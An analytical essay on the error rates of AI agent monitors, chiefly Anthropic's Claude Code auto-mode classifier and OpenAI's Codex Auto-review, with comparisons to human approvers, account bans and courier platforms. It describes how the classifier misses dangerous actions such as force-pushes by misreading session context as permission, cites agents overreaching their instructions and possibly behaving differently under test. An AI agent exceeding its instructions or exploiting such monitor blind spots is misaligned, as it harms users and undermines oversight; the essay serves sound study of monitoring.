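In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. As with Amazon's locked gates, a more accurate record of the event would not have helped. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than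 harm.

The false-positive rate is more reliable than the miss rate. It was measured on 10,000 actions, and the true rate for this kind of work is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The miss rate was measured on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Estimating the miss rate to within five percentage points would take about 220 dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, finding that many would mean searching more than two million actions.

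### False blocks in a long session

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or stops if no user is present.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 independent checks has a 33% chance (1 − 0.996^100) of at least one false block. With 500 checks, the chance is 87%. If every false block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Anthropic says the chance to retry makes false positives "survivable", because each one usually requires a single retry.

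That is true only if the next attempt gets a different answer. According to Anthropic's user documentation, repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the code repositories already linked to that folder as trusted. A company that stores files elsewhere may therefore see the same harmless action blocked every day until somebody adds that location to the settings.

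Suppose 100 sessions have 100 checks each and produce 40 false blocks in total. If the errors are independent, about 33 sessions have at least one. If the errors all come from one missing setting, they might fall on just five sessions, with eight blocks each. Those five sessions are much more likely to reach three blocks in a row, which interrupts the user. Independent errors would almost never cause that, since the chance that any three given checks all go wrong is about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row are therefore a sign that either the agent is persisting with something dangerous or the classifier keeps making the same mistake, and a person should find out which.

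An interruption can also delay work by far more than the time a retry takes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work in the morning. If false blocks had stopped that agent at 11 p.m., he would have lost most of the night's work.

### When almost every block is wrong

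Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million actions, the March error rates would produce these results:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 99.9% | 98% |

With both checks, the classifier blocks only one in 250 harmless actions, but dangerous actions are so rare that 98% of its blocks are wrong. If one action in 100 were dangerous, 32% of its blocks would be wrong.

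Whether 98% is acceptable depends on what a block does. The classifier here makes about 48 false blocks for every dangerous action it stops. If each false block makes the user wait ten seconds, the total is eight minutes, a short delay for saving a production database. If each interrupted a person for five minutes, the total would be four hours, which might still be worthwhile to save a database but not a folder of test files.

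Suppose a company used a monitor with the same error rates on a million accounts, 100 of which belonged to people misusing its service, and closed every account the monitor flagged. It would stop 83 abusers and shut out about 4,000 innocent customers. At the cost ratio of 50 used earlier for permanent deactivation, the break-even rate is about one innocent customer flagged in 600,000, and the monitor's rate would be about 2,400 times that.

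It is also unclear from the table whether the slower check is worth having. The check avoids about 81,000 false blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions, or roughly one for every 7,800 false blocks avoided. If each false block leads to a ten-second retry, 7,800 of them take about 22 hours. Someone protecting a hospital's records might accept that delay to stop one more dangerous command.

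Most users would not tolerate frequent false blocks, and they can turn the monitor off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Too many false blocks can therefore lead to more missed violations, because annoyed users stop using the monitor. Couriers can't switch off the platform's monitor, so a platform can ignore its false positives for much longer.

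### Figures from other tests

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a command can reach, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and Auto-review refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

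Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If all of these requests were harmless, its false-positive rate would be 0.9% per reviewed action, but users also approve some dangerous requests, so a few of the refusals may have been correct. Auto-review refused about 0.07% of all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox. Neither rate is directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the two companies differ in which actions they check.

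OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, compared with 83% for Anthropic's auto mode. But OpenAI's cases were synthetic while Anthropic's came from real sessions, so this doesn't show that Auto-review is better.

Error rates can vary greatly with the mix of cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when some similar jobs belonged to other people. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it judged (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the harder cases rather than to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. A company whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should therefore test the monitor on its own requests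 before relying on a vendor's figures.

Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a payroll and HR software company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce blocks in about 10% of sessions even if no session contained a dangerous action, assuming sessions averaged about 26 independent checks. Gusto would have to re-examine a random sample of the blocks to learn how useful they are.

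### Giving the second check new evidence

Auto mode's slower check reads the same text as the quick one, which limits how much it can improve on the first decision, because the text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. For instance, "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another, depending on the contents of a file that the command reads.

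In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in an isolated workspace and records what changes before an AI model decides whether to approve it. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the workspace. They tested the system on 102 dangerous tasks and a harmless version of each that used the same request and command, so any block of a harmless version was a false block.

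| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the model more of the conversation to read made it flag more tasks of every kind, much as a lower threshold would. Showing it the effects of the agent's actions let it distinguish dangerous tasks from their harmless counterparts, just as a video call can settle a dispute over a worker's selfie.

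New evidence is much cheaper to collect about agents than about people. On another set of tasks, collecting it raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, whereas an hour's investigation of a courier might cost $40. An operator can test an agent's command before it takes effect, but nobody can rerun a delivery to find out whether the gate was locked. Testing works only when the system can contain and reverse the command's effects, which it can't do once someone has received an email.

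### How well people do the same job

An error rate should also be compared with that of the alternative, which for auto mode is a person answering permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

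| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

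The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so the study may understate how carefully people protect their own projects. It also provides little information about false blocks. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and says that auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

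Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many are clicking without reading. But if only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, an attentive user would approve even more. The decline over a session is better evidence of inattention. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they may give more thought to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

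Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of this difference may come from the kind of work people do in each mode. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems, where mistakes do more damage.

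An independent study found people much more cautious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked the overreaching ones 59.6% of the time.

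Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read private messages", whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command among routine code. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were violations, which gave participants more reason to stay alert, and the session was short. The violations were also milder, and one was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed. Many people would call that helpful, so some of the "misses" may reflect a strict definition of a violation rather than careless approval.

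The base rate also affected the share of blocks that were wrong. The people who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the actions that the task required, compared with a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode. Yet only about 13% of their blocks were wrong, compared with 98% in the million-action example, because violations were common in the simulated day.

In another version of Yan's study, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first and sent ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven violations, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the violations and approved the rest.

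### When an AI company closes an account

AI companies also monitor their customers and ban those who seem to break the rules. A false positive here affects a person, who may need the account for work. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, 10.6% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed 0.37% of all bans. The error rate also depends on how many wrongly banned users never got their accounts back, which these figures don't show. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, about 47,000 bans (0.4% of the total) were wrongful if nine in ten wrongly banned users got their accounts back, and 420,000 (3.7%) if only one in ten did. Many of the banned accounts may have been disposable ones whose owners simply opened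 another. That would explain the low number of appeals, but we could infer nothing from it about the bans on ordinary customers.

To appeal, a user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can and asks for patience. A freelance programmer who relies on Claude Code could lose paid work in the meantime, much like a courier whose app has stopped working.

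Anthropic's reasons for banning users include breaking the terms of service, opening an account from an unsupported location and misusing the AI. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. If it was, and the bans were meant to enforce the location rule, they were rule errors, because a passport shows citizenship rather than where someone lives.

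Figures from other AI companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge some moderation decisions and that people oversee the automated tools. The counts are in separate data files, and the letter notes that OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions in them. Dividing successful complaints by these "suspensions" would make bans look more accurate than they are, because few people contest a warning.

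AI companies, like delivery platforms, could measure wrongful bans by re-reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen cases for each ban reason. They could also start with a milder response, as their own coding tools do. A company that suspects misuse might refuse the request or limit the account while it investigates, and close the account only when it has strong evidence.

### Workers, agents and the people around them

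Auto mode already matches its response to the certainty and the stakes. A "soft" rule blocks a destructive command, such as a force-push, unless the user asks for exactly that command. A "hard" rule, such as the ban on sending secret data outside the company, applies whatever the user says. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some customers add their own limits. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had stopped auto mode from approving emails and Slack messages to other people.

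A courier can object that they did not deserve to lose a month's income, but an agent has no wages to lose when a command is blocked. The tolerance can therefore depend almost entirely on how errors affect users and anyone the agent might harm. A platform usually penalises a courier after the fraud, partly to deter others, whereas auto mode stops the command before it runs. It therefore doesn't need the Becker corner's harsh penalties to make up for rare checks.

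Agents also make monitoring errors less independent. Thousands of customers may run copies of the same agent under the same classifier. If the classifier mistakes a common phrase for permission, it may do so for all of them, and rerunning it will often produce the same answer. A 17% miss rate could mean that every type of dangerous action has a 17% chance of getting through, or that some types almost always do. The second is worse because an agent that tends towards one of those types will cause the same damage repeatedly.

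One advantage of shared errors is that the developer can correct them for everyone at once. A driver who wins an appeal usually gets only his own account back. By contrast, if many customers override the same block, the developer can change the rule and test the new version on stored cases before releasing it. A bad update spreads just as quickly, so the test needs to cover both false blocks and misses. Agents may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so error rates from tests may not hold in ordinary use.

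A false block burdens the people who use and supervise the agent, but it is far easier to contest than a deactivation. Claude Code lists recent blocks, and the user can mark one for a retry with a single key or say in the next message that they intended the action. The list omits blocks caused by the classifier failing to return an answer, so the user has to look for those in the conversation. Preventing repeated blocks takes more work because someone has to describe the company's repositories, storage and internal websites to the classifier, though Claude Code can draft the description.

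*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The respondents were volunteers, so these shares may not hold for developers in general. But an employer that makes staff approve every command, and then blames them for the one they missed, is asking for more attention than most people can sustain.

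The employer could instead let a monitor handle routine commands and give staff time to examine the few that could do lasting damage. The employer should count that time as a cost of running the agent. If an employee misses a dangerous command, the employer should check how many prompts that person had already answered that day before considering a penalty.
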